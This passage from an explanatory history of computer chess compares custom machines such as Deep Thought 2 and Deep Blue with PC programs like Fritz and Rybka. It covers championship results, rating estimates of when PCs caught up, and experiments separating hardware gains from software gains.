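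Rajlich and the programmer Chris Whittington complained to FIDE's ethics commission. The commission ruled in 2014, and the parties received the decision the following year. *The Rybka - ICGA Ethics Judgement* (2015), a post on the blog Chess for All Ages, quotes part of the decision. The commission found that the ICGA had imposed a lifetime ban without a clear basis in its statutes or enough procedural safeguards for Rajlich. It gave the ICGA a warning and told it to change its statutes.

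The quoted passage contains criticism of the punishment but no finding on whether Rajlich copied any code. FIDE's *List of Decisions*, which covers cases up to 2025, includes no later case about Rybka. The plagiarism ruling is therefore still based on the ICGA's own investigation.

Both sides accept that Rajlich studied Fruit closely and used its ideas, which matters more to the history of PC chess than the outcome does. The disqualification does not change how well Rybka played, so its results are still evidence of what a PC program could do.

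### Did the ideas come from the laboratories?

PC programs owed a lot to published research, but much less to the custom machines themselves. Nobody could copy Belle's circuits or Deep Blue's chips onto a PC. The clearest contributions from the machines' builders are singular extensions, which Stockfish later adopted, and Thompson's endgame tables. Goetsch and Campbell's paper may have persuaded some programmers to try null moves, but others had described the idea earlier.

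The written record probably exaggerates the role of research, because academics published their ideas with dates and commercial programmers had good reason to hide theirs. Morsch and others may have found several methods independently and left no proof. Before 2005, outsiders could only guess at what the leading commercial programs contained.

Inventing a search method often seems to have been easier than making it work well. Late move reductions were described in print by 1989, but they changed computer chess only after Fruit and Glaurung, whose source code was public, used them successfully. Null moves also came into general use long after the Soviet work on them. The PC programmers' main contribution was to make these risky shortcuts reliable enough to win games. They needed the shortcuts more than IBM did because they could not make up for a wasteful search by adding more chips.

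## What happened when custom machines and PC programs played each other?

Custom machines and PC programs met mainly at open computer championships, where entrants could use any hardware. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) ran the North American championship, and the International Computer Chess Association held a world championship every three years. Both lasted only five rounds and paired entrants with similar scores.

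| Championship | Winner, with points out of 5 | Winner's hardware | Custom machines' points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM, November 1991 | Deep Thought 2, 5 | 24 chess processors | Deep Thought 2, 5; Hitech, 2.5 |
| World, Madrid, November 1992 | ChessMachine, 4.5 | Microprocessor on a card in a PC | Hitech, 3 |
| ACM, February 1993 | Socrates II, 4.5 | PC | Hitech, 3 |
| ACM, June 1994 | Deep Thought 2, 4 | Chess processors | Deep Thought 2, 4 |
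| World, Hong Kong, May 1995 | Fritz, 4 and a play-off win | PC | Deep Thought 2, 3.5; Hitech, 3 |

### The championships before 1995

*The 22d Annual ACM International Computer Chess Championship* (Kopec, Newborn and Valvo, 1992) reports that in 1991 Deep Thought 2, IBM's interim machine, searched five million positions per second and looked ten plies ahead on most moves. A PC program, Marty Hirsch's M-Chess, came second in the championship with 4 points. It lost only to Deep Thought 2 and beat Hitech in the last round.

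The game between the top two, Deep Thought 2 and M-Chess, was close. Deep Thought 2 had slightly better pawns, but its team worried that this wouldn't be enough to win. On move 38, in a rook ending, M-Chess needed to advance a pawn to give its king a way out of the coming attacks. It captured a pawn instead and lost. Valvo, an International Master, wrote that M-Chess "just could not look deeply enough" to find the right move.

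Deep Thought 2 missed the next two championships, and entries running on microprocessors won both. The ChessMachine, which won in Madrid, ran a version of Ed Schröder's Rebel on a general-purpose ARM processor, on a card that plugged into a PC. It checkmated Hitech on move 68 in the second round (Chessprogramming wiki, *WCCC 1992*), and Hitech finished seventh of 22. Three months later, Socrates II won the ACM title on a 486 PC, a point ahead of Cray Blitz, which ran on an eight-processor supercomputer.

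Hitech was no longer a good test of what special hardware could do. According to ICGA's *Hitech*, the machine dated from 1985 and still searched only 120,000 positions per second ten years later. Its team also used it for research, and in Madrid it ran B*, an experimental selective search. It scored 4 points at the 1986 world championship, 3.5 in 1989 and 3 in 1992.

Even so, the older Hitech won two of its three games in these years against the ChessMachine, the new world champion. Chessprogramming wiki's *ACM 1991* records one win a year before Madrid, and its *ACM 1993* records a second three months after Madrid.

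Favorites could also fail to win such short events outright. In 1989 Deep Thought entered the ACM championship rated almost 200 points, a full rating class, above the other entrants. It lost in the last round and shared first place with Hitech, according to a summary on the ACM's page for *The 22d annual ACM international computer chess championship*.

Deep Thought 2 returned in June 1994 with new software and won all four games it played, but it forfeited its second-round game against M-Chess. Hsu (1994), in *DT2 games in ACM 94*, explains that four inches of rain fell in an hour at Hawthorne, New York, where the machine was running, and cut off its power before the game. Because the two hadn't played, the organizers could pair them again in the last round, and Deep Thought 2 won in 36 moves.

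Deep Thought 2 was luckier against Zarkov, the eventual runner-up. It ran out of prepared moves on move nine and soon got into trouble, but Zarkov's position then collapsed, and Hsu called the game "a lucky escape".

In the fourth round, Deep Thought 2 beat Star Socrates, which ran on a general-purpose supercomputer and, by Hsu's estimate, searched roughly as many positions per second. Star Socrates used null-move pruning, and its printouts showed searches two or three plies deeper than Deep Thought 2's, but Hsu thought Deep Thought 2 had looked about ten plies further in the lines that mattered. He avoided null moves because "I prefer to be conservative", though he believed that a program needed both pruning and extensions. The game is only weak evidence for Hsu's approach, since he thought Star Socrates had probably not yet reached its full strength.

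### Hong Kong, 1995

The eighth world computer chess championship was held at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in May 1995, with 24 entrants. IBM entered Deep Thought 2 under the name "Deep Blue prototype". Quah (1995), in *When computers play chess*, describes it as an IBM workstation in the United States with 14 additional processors, which sent its moves over the internet.

The machine had no Deep Blue chips because IBM was still designing them. Hsu (1995), in *Deep Blue vs Kasparov, and some thoughts on 8th WCCC*, says that Deep Thought 2 had been switched off for most of the previous six months because the team needed its only computer with enough memory to simulate the new chip. The simulation ran at about one position per second.

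The name has caused confusion. An ICCA news release (1994) had already credited "DEEP BLUE" with Deep Thought 2's ACM title, and the game collection *Deep Blue (computer)* also lists the Hong Kong games under that name. ChessBase correctly calls the machine a prototype but wrongly dates the championship to May 1996, three months after the first real Deep Blue played Kasparov.

ICGA's *8th World Computer Chess Championship* gives the final standings, and Quah lists the hardware:

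| Place | Program | Hardware | Points | Total points of its five opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fritz | 90 MHz Pentium PC | 4, and won the play-off | 12 |
| 2 | Star Socrates | Supercomputer with 1,824 processors | 4 | 12.5 |
| 3 | Deep Blue prototype | 14 chess processors | 3.5 | 16.5 |
| 4 | Frenchess | Cray supercomputer | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| 5 | Junior | 90 MHz Pentium PC | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| 8 | Hitech | Workstation with chess circuits | 3 | 15 |

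Deep Thought 2 had much harder opponents than Fritz did. Its opponents averaged 3.3 points, while Fritz's averaged 2.4. Deep Thought 2 beat Star Socrates, but Fritz lost to Schach 3.0, another PC program, which finished eleventh.

Before the last round, Deep Thought 2 had 3.5 points from four games, and Fritz had 3. A win against Fritz would have given Deep Thought 2 the title, and a draw would have left it tied with Star Socrates at 4 points. Hsu put Deep Thought 2's chance of winning the championship at about 50 percent before the event and 90 percent before the final round. The team had already played Fritz in test games and, Hsu wrote, "pretty much clobbered" it.

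### How Fritz beat Deep Thought 2

Deep Thought 2 played White. Fritz played a line of the Sicilian Defense and advanced a pawn to f4 before developing a bishop. Players usually develop the bishop first, but the two orders can lead to the same position.

IBM's database of past games included Fritz's unusual move order, and those games suggested that White should move its c-pawn or g-pawn one square rather than castle on either side. But Deep Thought 2's opening book, which a program had compiled automatically, ended right after Fritz's pawn move. The machine had to find its own reply, and it castled.

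Deep Thought 2 castled, missing that this let Fritz force at least a draw by repeating the position. Its chess processors could not recognize repeated positions. Robert Hyatt of Cray Blitz explained in the same online discussion that the workstation could detect repetitions in the first few plies, but the processors that searched deeper had no record of the earlier moves. Hsu thought the machine would not have castled if its processors could have detected repetitions. The same weakness had contributed to its draw with the PC program WChess earlier in the tournament. IBM fixed this problem in the 1997 Deep Blue chip.

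Deep Thought 2 later found a better defensive move with its g-pawn, but the telephone connection failed at that moment. After the restart, it didn't have enough time to find the move again. Instead it advanced its c-pawn, which let Fritz's queen join the attack, and it lost in 39 moves. Hsu thought the g-pawn move would have held against Fritz, though perhaps not against Kasparov.

Fritz then won the play-off against Star Socrates, again with help from its opening book. Grandmaster Robert Byrne told Hsu that Fritz had used an old line that was dangerous for an unprepared opponent. Hsu congratulated the person who had prepared Fritz's book and promised to take IBM's preparation much more seriously.

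The Chinese University of Hong Kong's *Computer Chess Championship Held in Hong Kong for the First Time* (1995) also credits Fritz's opening library for the win over IBM. But it suggests that Fritz's championship win showed that chess knowledge is perhaps more important than computing power. The games don't support such a broad conclusion. Fritz benefited from moves that a person had chosen in advance, so beating Deep Thought 2 doesn't show that Fritz had the better evaluation function.

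### What five rounds could show

The programmers at Hong Kong complained that a five-round championship depended too much on luck and asked for seven rounds. Hsu would have preferred each entrant to play all the others twice, but with 24 entrants that would have taken 46 rounds.

Fritz's win was an achievement for a PC, but a single game is weak evidence of the two machines' relative strength. Ignoring draws, Fritz would win 50 percent of its games against an equal opponent and 15 percent against one rated 300 points higher. Its win is thus about three times as likely if the machines were equal as if Deep Thought 2 was 300 points stronger. IBM's test games suggested that Deep Thought 2 was stronger, though Hsu didn't say how many there were.

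Deep Thought 2's full record also suggests that it was still stronger than most of its rivals. It scored 12.5 points from the 14 games it actually played at the 1991, 1994 and 1995 championships. Under the Elo formula, that score implies a rating about 370 points above its average opponent's. It scored 4.5 points in its six games against M-Chess, the ChessMachine, WChess and Fritz, which implies an advantage of about 190 points. Six games are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the PC programs were improving throughout this period. The Hong Kong result showed that a PC program could win the world title with a strong custom machine in the field, but not that PCs had caught up.

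### Hsu's laboratory games

In early 1997 the Deep Blue team tested a single new chip against two leading PC programs. A hardware fault had slowed the chip to between 7 and 14 percent of its normal speed, about as fast as the fastest PC program. Hsu reports that it won all ten games.

The Elo formula gives a lower limit for the chip's rating advantage. If the chip had a probability *p* of winning each game, its chance of winning ten in a row was *p*¹⁰. This is 5 percent when *p* is 0.741, which corresponds to a lead of 183 rating points. With any smaller lead, a 10–0 result would have been less than 5 percent likely. Hsu gives the limit as 200 points, at which the chance is about 6 percent. Allowing for draws would raise the limit, because a player who sometimes draws needs a higher rating to have the same chance of winning every game.

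Because the two sides searched at similar speeds, the chip's advantage must have come mostly from how it chose and judged positions. A match with the full Deep Blue could not have shown this. But the calculation treats the ten games as independent. Hsu noticed serious weaknesses in the PC programs' positional play, which the chip exploited repeatedly. If it won several games in much the same way, those wins are weaker evidence than the same number of independent wins would be.

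The team played another 30 games using either one chip or the single-workstation Deep Blue Jr. Over all 40 games, the chess chips lost two points and scored 95 percent:

rating difference = 400 × log₁₀(0.95 / 0.05) = about 511 points

Hsu gives a range of 300 to 500 points, depending on the formula. A common shortcut, which multiplies the share of wins minus the share of losses by 400, gives 360. The small sample adds uncertainty. If the two lost points came from two defeats, the 95 percent range under the Elo formula is about 280 to 880 points.

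The 40 games combine results from different configurations, so neither figure describes a single machine. Because some of the later games used more chips than the first ten, we can't tell from the 95 percent score how strong the chip was at the same speed as a PC.

Outsiders couldn't check these results, because the chip's designer reported them in an article that doesn't name the opponents or give the moves, time limits or opening books. Hyatt (1997) quotes notes from a lecture by Murray Campbell, in which the note-taker identified the programs in the ten-game test as Rebel 7 and Genius 5. Both were well-known commercial programs, which makes the result more impressive.

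Hsu refused to give practice games to Kasparov before the rematch, arguing that no contender for the world title would release games from the last six months of preparation (Price, 1998, *Deep Blue -- Part II*). That was a reasonable excuse for secrecy before May 1997, but it doesn't explain why the games against PC programs remained private afterward.

In 1999 a German magazine reported that Rebel had beaten Deep Blue Junior 3–0 in fast games over the internet. Rebel's website also quotes a reply from Hsu and Campbell, who said Rebel had played a demonstration version that ran on one chip and took one second per move, whatever time limit the user set. IBM had built it to play hundreds of customers at once. Under those conditions, the 3–0 score is no better evidence of the full Deep Blue's strength than Fritz's win in Hong Kong.

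Hsu warned that the 300-to-500-point estimate had "no bearing on the real playing strength" of his machines, because they had kept exploiting the same weaknesses in their opponents. Results against people suggest a much smaller lead. Deep Blue Jr.'s practice games against grandmasters pointed to a rating about 150 points above Fritz's 1995 performance at Katowice, and PC programs had two more years to improve by 1997. The forty games are good evidence that the chess chips could beat leading PC programs of the time, but they greatly overstate how much better than those programs the chips would have done against people.

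## When did an ordinary PC reach Deep Blue's strength?

PC programs probably caught up with Deep Blue between 2000 and 2006, three to nine years after it beat Kasparov. Nobody can narrow this to a single year, because no later PC program played the full machine and Deep Blue's strength is uncertain.

### How uncertain is Deep Blue's rating?

Deep Blue scored 3.5 out of six (58.3 percent) against Kasparov in 1997. By the Elo formula, that score gives a performance rating 58 points above the opponent's rating, so Hsu's performance figure of 2875 implies a rating of about 2820 for Kasparov.

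The individual results show how wide the margin is. Deep Blue won two games, drew three and lost one:

- Average score per game: 0.583
- Standard deviation of a single game: 0.34
- Standard error over six games: 0.34 ÷ √6 = 0.14
- 95 percent range: 0.583 ± 1.96 × 0.14, or about 0.31 to 0.86

A player who scores 0.31 per game against Kasparov is about 140 points weaker than he is, and one who scores 0.86 is about 310 points stronger. The match result is therefore consistent with any rating for Deep Blue from about 2680, which many grandmasters have passed, to about 3130, which no human has come near.

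### Raw speed

PCs were still far slower than Deep Blue when they began to beat world champions. In about 2006, the programmer Jeff Atwood ran the chess program Fritz's speed test on a new home PC with an Intel Core 2 Duo processor (*Chess: Computer v. Human*). It searched 4.45 million positions per second. Deep Blue had averaged 126 million against Kasparov, 28 times as many.

Atwood's PC was about as fast as Deep Thought 2 had been 15 years earlier, in 1991. The fastest commercial program of early 1997 searched only 140,000 to 350,000 positions per second, so PCs had taken even longer to reach Belle's 1980 speed.

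By these figures, PC speeds doubled every 1.9 to 2.6 years from early 1997 to late 2006. At that pace, a PC would have reached Deep Blue's average speed between about 2016 and 2019, a lag of 19 to 22 years. Atwood also cites a January 2006 article in the technology magazine ExtremeTech, which estimated that matching Deep Blue's speed would take 24 computers with four processor cores each.

Positions per second are a poor guide to strength, though, because PC programs skipped many positions that Deep Blue searched. The same article suggested that, for this reason, a fast desktop running Deep Fritz might already match Deep Blue, but it offered no games as evidence.

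### Matches against world champions

Between 2002 and 2006, PC programs played four matches against Kasparov or Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title in 2000:

| Match | Program | Hardware | Program's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kramnik, Bahrain, October 2002 | Deep Fritz | Server with eight 900 MHz Pentium III processors | 4–4 |
| Kasparov, New York, January–February 2003 | Deep Junior | Four 1.9 GHz Pentium 4 processors | 3–3 |
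| Kasparov, New York, November 2003 | X3D Fritz | Four 2.8 GHz Xeon processors | 2–2 |
| Kramnik, Bonn, November–December 2006 | Deep Fritz | Server with two dual-core 3 GHz Xeon processors | 4–2 |

All four computers used processors that anyone could buy, but none was a typical home PC. The Bahrain machine was a Compaq server with four gigabytes of memory. ChessBase described it as "much more powerful than the common dual systems" in a message in the forum discussion *Which CPUs was used against Kramnik in 2002 ?* (Lejeune and Kaufman). It searched 3.5 million positions per second according to that message, and about three million according to ChessBase's later report on the match.

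Kramnik had months to study Deep Fritz before the Bahrain match, and its programmers could not change it. In long games he could stop after move 56 and analyze the position overnight with his own copy. Kasparov had none of these advantages against Deep Blue in 1997. Dawn's *Kramnik trounces Deep Fritz* (2002) reported that Kramnik led 2.5–0.5 after three games. He then lost the fifth game through a blunder and the sixth after a risky sacrifice. Later analysis suggested that he had resigned the sixth in a position he could have drawn.

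Kasparov also let a lead slip against Deep Junior. He won the first game in 27 moves with an improvement he had prepared at home, but lost the third after having the better position for most of it. *Kasparov - Deep Junior, New York, 2003* reports that in the last game Kasparov offered a draw and Junior's team declined. The team then offered one itself, just as the commentators were predicting winning chances for Kasparov, and he accepted because his priority was not to lose. FIDE's *Surprise Draw Ends Man vs Machine Match 3:3* (2003) called Kasparov's offer strange. The level score was therefore partly due to caution on both sides, and Junior's programmers, rather than the program, made its decisions about draws.

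During that match, ChessBase, which sold Junior, ran a report headlined *'Deep Junior is clearly better than Deep Blue'* (2003). The match ended in a 3–3 draw, which gave little support for "clearly". Deep Junior searched about two to three million positions per second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Deep Junior 7.0 chess program*, or about one-fiftieth of Deep Blue's average.

The three drawn matches are more informative when combined. The programs scored nine points out of 18, with four wins, four losses and ten draws. The calculation used for Deep Blue places them within about 110 rating points of the champions, who were rated around 2800 or a little higher. This range is narrower than Deep Blue's and lies mostly inside it. The PC programs of 2002 and 2003 could have been as strong as Deep Blue, but these results can't show that they were.

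At the time, the statistician Jeff Sonas was not convinced that computers would pull ahead. In a passage that Atwood quotes, Sonas observed that players rated above 2700 were drawing match after match against computers, and that the rest of the top 200 were scoring the same 35 to 40 percent as a few years earlier. He thought the best humans were improving as fast as the programs.

The Bonn match was evidence against that view. Friedel (2022), in *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6.1)*, reports that Kramnik again had a copy of the program in advance and could watch its screen for as long as it was playing moves from its opening book. He called Deep Fritz the favorite and put his own chances at 40 to 50 percent. In one position from the second game, the server searched about 9.5 million positions per second and had reached a depth of 18 plies after 28 seconds, with some lines extended to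 53.

Kramnik made the most famous mistake of these matches in that second game. He had pressed for a win, but by move 34 the game was heading for a draw. He then offered an exchange of queens and overlooked that Deep Fritz could checkmate him on the next move. "I cannot really find any explanation," he said afterward. He drew the next three games, played for a win in the last, and lost that too.

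If Kramnik had drawn the second game, Deep Fritz would have won 3.5–2.5, the same score by which Deep Blue beat Kasparov. The match would therefore still be a useful comparison without the blunder. The Washington Times (2006) wrote that Kramnik had at times played near-perfect chess and still only drawn, and that people had already accepted that machines had "a clear edge".

By this measure, a PC program drew with a world champion five and a half years after Deep Blue's win and beat one after nine and a half. Both programs ran on powerful servers, but home PCs were not far behind. Atwood's desktop was faster than the server that drew with Kramnik in 2002. The Bonn server was about twice as fast as the desktop, which adds roughly 70 rating points by the SSDF's rule.

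### The SSDF list

The SSDF's ratings rest on many more games than the matches, all played on ordinary computers. These are the leaders at the end of selected years:

| Year | Leading program | Test computer | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | HIARCS 6.0 | 200 MHz Pentium | 2418 |
| 1999 | Chess Tiger 12.0 | 450 MHz K6-2 | 2594 |
| 2001 | Chess Tiger 14.0 | 1.2 GHz Athlon | 2709 |
| 2002 | Deep Fritz 7.0 | 1.2 GHz Athlon | 2759 |
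| 2003 | Shredder 7.04 | 1.2 GHz Athlon | 2791 |
| 2004 | Shredder 8.0 | 1.2 GHz Athlon | 2800 |
| 2005 | Shredder 9.0 | 1.2 GHz Athlon | 2808 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 1.2 GHz Athlon | 2902 |
| 2007 | Rybka 2.3.1 | 1.2 GHz Athlon | 2935 |
| 2008 | Deep Rybka 3 | 2.4 GHz quad-core Intel | 3238 |

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses this list to date superhuman chess to 2006. Rybka's rating that year, 2902, was higher than Kasparov's record of 2851 and the 2882 that Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. It was also the first year-end rating to exceed Deep Blue's 2875, a lag of nine years.

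Given the margin of error in Deep Blue's rating, that figure could be as low as four years or as high as 11. The top program on the list passed 2680, the low end of the margin, in 2001 and 3130, the high end, in 2008.

The date also depends on whether the SSDF's 100-point cut to its ratings in 2000 was the right size. Without it, the top rating would have passed 2875 in 2003. If the ratings needed another 100-point cut, the date would move to 2008. Tomic (2000) argued in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate* that no single cut could be right for every program, because the list rated the best programs too high and the weakest too low.

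The Bahrain match offers a rough check on the SSDF ratings. Deep Fritz 7 was rated 2759 on one 1.2 GHz processor. The eight-processor server used in the match had at most six times the computing power, by clock speed, which could have added up to 180 points. Programs never get the full benefit of extra processors, so a rating between 2800 and 2900 seems reasonable. A 4–4 draw with a player rated around 2800 suggests that the SSDF ratings were about right or slightly too high, although eight games leave a margin of error of nearly 200 points.

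The SSDF's slow test computer is a reason to put the date earlier. The SSDF still used its 1.2 GHz machine in 2006, when better home PCs had been on sale for years. If each doubling of speed adds 70 points, Shredder 8.0 would have scored about 2870 in 2004 on a PC twice as fast. The SSDF list is therefore consistent with a home PC matching Deep Blue two years before Rybka's rating appeared.

### Regan's ratings of the moves

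Regan calculates a player's rating from the moves in three steps:

1. The PC program Rybka 3 analyzes each position to a reported depth of 13 plies and gives a value to essentially every legal move.
2. A statistical model estimates how likely a player of each rating would be to choose each move. Regan fitted it to thousands of games by people rated from 1600 to 2700.
3. The model finds the rating that best matches the moves the player chose. It allows for the larger errors that people make when one side already has an advantage.

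Suppose the best move keeps a position level, a second loses a tenth of a pawn, and a third loses a whole pawn. A grandmaster may often choose the second move, but not the third. Regan leaves out each side's first eight moves, which often come from memory, along with repeated positions and positions where one side leads by more than three pawns. This leaves 205 of Deep Blue's moves from 1997.

These are his ratings for Deep Blue and the main PC programs that followed it, with margins of two standard errors, or about 95 percent:

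| Program and event | Rating from moves | Margin | Moves analyzed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue against Kasparov, 1997 | 2850 | ±190 | 205 |
| Deep Junior at Dortmund, 2000 | 2845 | ±165 | 300 |
| Deep Fritz against Kramnik, 2002 | 3055 | ±140 | 221 |
| Deep Junior against Kasparov, 2003 | 2855 | ±275 | 148 |
| X3D Fritz against Kasparov, 2003 | 2955 | ±175 | 107 |
| Deep Fritz against Kramnik, 2006 | 2985 | ±160 | 208 |
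| Pocket Fritz at Buenos Aires, 2009 | 2905 | ±165 | 290 |

Deep Junior's estimated strength reached Deep Blue's in July 2000, a lag of only three years. But the estimated difference between the two has a margin of error of about 250 points either way, so Junior could still have been much weaker. Its results at Dortmund suggest that it was, since it scored 4.5 points from nine games against some of the world's best grandmasters. That is a performance rating of about 2700, 175 points below Deep Blue's in 1997.

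The case for 2002 is stronger. Deep Fritz rates 205 points higher than Deep Blue, although the margin of error on that difference is about 235 points. Deep Fritz also faced stronger play. It drew with Kramnik in Bahrain, where he was playing at his best and Regan rates his moves at 2885. Deep Blue narrowly beat Kasparov in 1997, when he was playing well below his usual level and Regan rates his moves at only 2585. Some of that gap could reflect the positions each machine created.

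Combining the three matches of 2002 and 2003, weighted by their precision, gives the PC programs a rating of about 2995, with a margin of error of 100. Their lead over Deep Blue is still too small to rule out chance, because Deep Blue's margin of error is so large and no one can add to the 205 moves used to estimate its rating.

Regan gives other warnings about these figures. The method actually measures similarity to Rybka 3, which could favor later PC programs, some of which used ideas from the same published sources as Rybka. It also distinguishes players less well as ratings approach 3100, and all the ratings in the table are higher than those of the human games Regan used to fit the model.

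The forum discussion *Performancerating of Kasparov and Deep Blue in their matches* also estimates Deep Blue's rating from its moves, and gives 2837 for 1997, close to Regan's figure. The two estimates differ more for 1996, so the forum's shows Deep Blue improving by 124 points between the matches, while Regan's shows it falling by 65. With so few moves to analyze, a difference of 100 or 200 points between two machines is weak evidence that one was stronger.

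Regan concludes that off-the-shelf hardware and software reached championship quality "not long after" Deep Blue retired. The evidence supports a date of 2002 better than one of 2000.

### A phone at grandmaster level

In August 2009, Pocket Fritz 4 won the Mercosur Cup in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. It ran on an HTC Touch HD, a phone with a 528 MHz processor, according to *Mercosur Cup 2009* by HIARCS, which made the program's chess engine. Pocket Fritz's programmer, Stanislav Tsukrov, said it searched fewer than 20,000 positions per second. Belle searched eight times as many in 1980, and Deep Blue over 6,000 times as many in 1997.

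Pocket Fritz had improved quickly. According to *Pocket Fritz 3 Wins 'Human' Chess Tourney*, the previous version won the same tournament a year earlier with 8 points out of 10, against a field with an average rating of 2410. Desktop programs had been winning this kind of event for longer. In *Shredder 9.0 wins the Copa Mercosur* (2005), ChessBase wrote that a program sold on CD running on standard hardware would now win any regular chess tournament.

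ChessBase's *Breakthrough performance by Pocket Fritz 4 in Buenos Aires* (2009) gives the phone a performance rating of 2938, while other accounts give 2898. The figures differ because the Elo formula adds 511 points to the opponents' average rating for a 95 percent score, and FIDE's printed table adds 470. Both figures fit an average opponent rating of just under 2430.

Either number is higher than Kasparov's record rating, as HIARCS pointed out, but the comparison makes the phone look too strong. Most of its opponents were far below championship level, and a player rated as low as about 2740 could score 95 percent over ten games. Regan's 2905 is better evidence that the phone played at Deep Blue's level, because it doesn't depend directly on the opponents' ratings. If he is right, a phone matched Deep Blue 12 years later.

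### Master and grandmaster level

The earlier custom machines had similar leads. Belle became a master in 1983 with an American rating of about 2200. The SSDF first estimated that American ratings were about 150 points higher than Swedish ones, but later lowered that estimate to about 50. Belle's rating on the Swedish scale would therefore be roughly 2050 to 2150.

The best microcomputer had an SSDF rating of 2027 at the end of 1989, 2138 in 1990 and 2174 in 1992. By these figures, microcomputers caught up with Belle between 1990 and 1992. But these ratings appear to include a 100-point cut that the SSDF made in 2000 because newer programs were rated too high. Without that cut, microcomputers would have reached Belle's level between 1988 and 1990. The Chess Programming Wiki records another cut, of about 70 points, in 1989, so the rating level was uncertain even then. Microcomputers lagged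 Belle by five to nine years.

Most of these microcomputers were dedicated chess computers. A program on a standard PC first led the list at the end of 1993, ten years after Belle's title. That program was Genius 2.0, rated 2235 on a 486.

Fritz's grandmaster-level performance at Katowice in May 1995 came six and a half years after Deep Thought shared first place at Long Beach. Fritz's later results suggest this was not just luck. ChessBase reports performance ratings of 2727 against Slovenia's Olympiad team in 1996 and 2700 at a grandmaster tournament in Cologne in December 1997, though it gives no time limits for these games.

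The SSDF list suggests a slightly longer lag. Deep Thought's American rating of 2552 converts to between 2400 and 2500 on the SSDF scale. The leading PC program passed that level between 1997 and 1999, or between 1995 and 1997 if the later cut to SSDF ratings is ignored.

### How long was the lead?

The lags vary much more between yardsticks than between machines:

| Level reached | Custom machine | PC program or microcomputer | Catch-up lag |
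|---|---|---|---|
| Master, by the SSDF list | Belle, 1983 | Leading microcomputers, 1988–1992 | 5–9 years |
| Grandmaster, by one tournament | Deep Thought, 1988 | Fritz, 1995 | 6.5 years |
| Grandmaster, by the SSDF list | Deep Thought, 1988 | Leading PC programs, 1995–1999 | 7–11 years |
| Deep Blue's move quality | Deep Blue, 1997 | Deep Junior, 2000 | 3 years |
| At least a draw in a match with a world champion | Deep Blue, 1997 | Deep Fritz, 2002 | 5.5 years |
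| Victory in a match with a world champion | Deep Blue, 1997 | Deep Fritz, 2006 | 9.5 years |
| Deep Blue's performance rating, by the SSDF list | Deep Blue, 1997 | Rybka, 2006 | 9 years, with a range of 4–11 |
| Deep Blue's move quality, on a phone | Deep Blue, 1997 | Pocket Fritz, 2009 | 12 years |
| Deep Blue's speed | Deep Blue, 1997 | Still 28 times slower in 2006 | 19–22 years, if the trend continued |

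The nine and a half years between the two match victories probably overstate Deep Blue's lead in strength, because a PC program could easily have won a match sooner. Kramnik and Kasparov played three matches against programs in 2002 and 2003 and lost none of them. If the two sides were equally strong and drew as often as they actually did, the programs had about a three in four chance of winning at least one match.

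A PC program therefore most likely matched Deep Blue around 2002 or 2003, running on a multiprocessor server. A good home PC probably reached that strength a year or more later. Special hardware beat the world champion five to ten years before a PC program would have.

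## How much of the catching up came from faster processors, and how much from better programs?

Better programs probably account for half to two-thirds of the strength that PC programs gained from 1997 to 2006, and faster processors for the rest. Published estimates of software's share range from 12 to about 70 percent. They cover different periods, and the benefit of a better program also depends on the computer that runs it.

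### Three sources of progress

In 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for an experiment that would separate the causes of progress in chess engines. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano, 2021) divides that progress into three parts: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. Christiano wanted to know how easily software improves, as a guide to the future of AI, and chose chess because it has a long history and a consistent measure of strength.

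The third part is the hardest to measure. In *Hardware vs Software*, a 2008 forum discussion, the programmer Don Dailey gave the example of the transposition table, a big software advance that was impractical until computers had enough memory. Another participant credited a "synergistic effect" rather than either hardware or software. In *Computer chess progress over say the last 20 years?* (2016), Robert Hyatt, who wrote Crafty, similarly said that full-width search had been too slow to be useful until the fast mainframes of the 1970s.

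Christiano proposed two matches between an old program and a new one:

1. The old program runs on a computer of its own time. How little computing does the new program need to beat it?
2. The new program runs on a modern computer. How much computing does the old program need to beat it?

The new program might win the first match with 1 percent of the old computer's power, while the old program might need 10,000 times the modern computer's power to win the second. The first result measures how much software improved at the task the old program was built for, while the second also includes the benefit of adapting software to bigger computers.

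Christiano suggested comparing the version of Fritz that won the 1995 world championship with a 2021 version of Stockfish. In the first match, both would use only as much memory as the old computer had. Christiano also preferred to leave out any opening books and endgame tables that would have taken too much computing to prepare in 1995.

### Stockfish on a 1994 computer

A user of the online forum LessWrong called hippke had already tried something close to the first match. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) describes 10,000 simulated games between Stockfish 8, released in 2016, and slower copies of itself, with some older programs for calibration. To imitate slower processors, hippke limited the number of positions Stockfish could search, then used benchmarks to match these limits to processor speeds in MIPS (millions of instructions per second).

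Stockfish's rating fell to 2850, about Kasparov's level, when it was limited to 68 MIPS. A 100 MHz 486, a desktop processor introduced in 1994, runs at 70 MIPS. By this estimate, an ordinary PC running Stockfish could have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue beat him.

In 2021 hippke repeated the experiment and published more of the numbers in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. The starting point was Stockfish's rating of 3302 on the CCRL list, another rating list for chess programs, when it searched 17.5 million positions per move. Stockfish then played against a copy with half the time, and hippke subtracted the difference in strength. Repeating this 12 times gave a scale, of which these are selected points:

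| Positions searched per move | Stockfish 8's estimated rating |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 |
| 137,000 | 2977 |
| 68,000 | 2802 |
| 17,000 | 2439 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

A rating of 2850 takes about 83,000 positions per move. Extra speed helps much less at the top of the scale, where doubling the number of positions added only 14 points, than at the bottom, where it added 335.

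This time hippke used Stockfish's measured speed on old PCs instead of MIPS, and moved the date for Kasparov's level from 1994 to 1997. The published measurements fit an earlier date better. Searching 83,000 positions in three minutes requires a speed of about 460 positions per second. A 33 MHz 386 from 1989 could search about 1,000 per second, and a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 could search 6,200. But hippke warned that the match between speeds and years could be wrong by "a factor of a few".

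### Objections to the experiment

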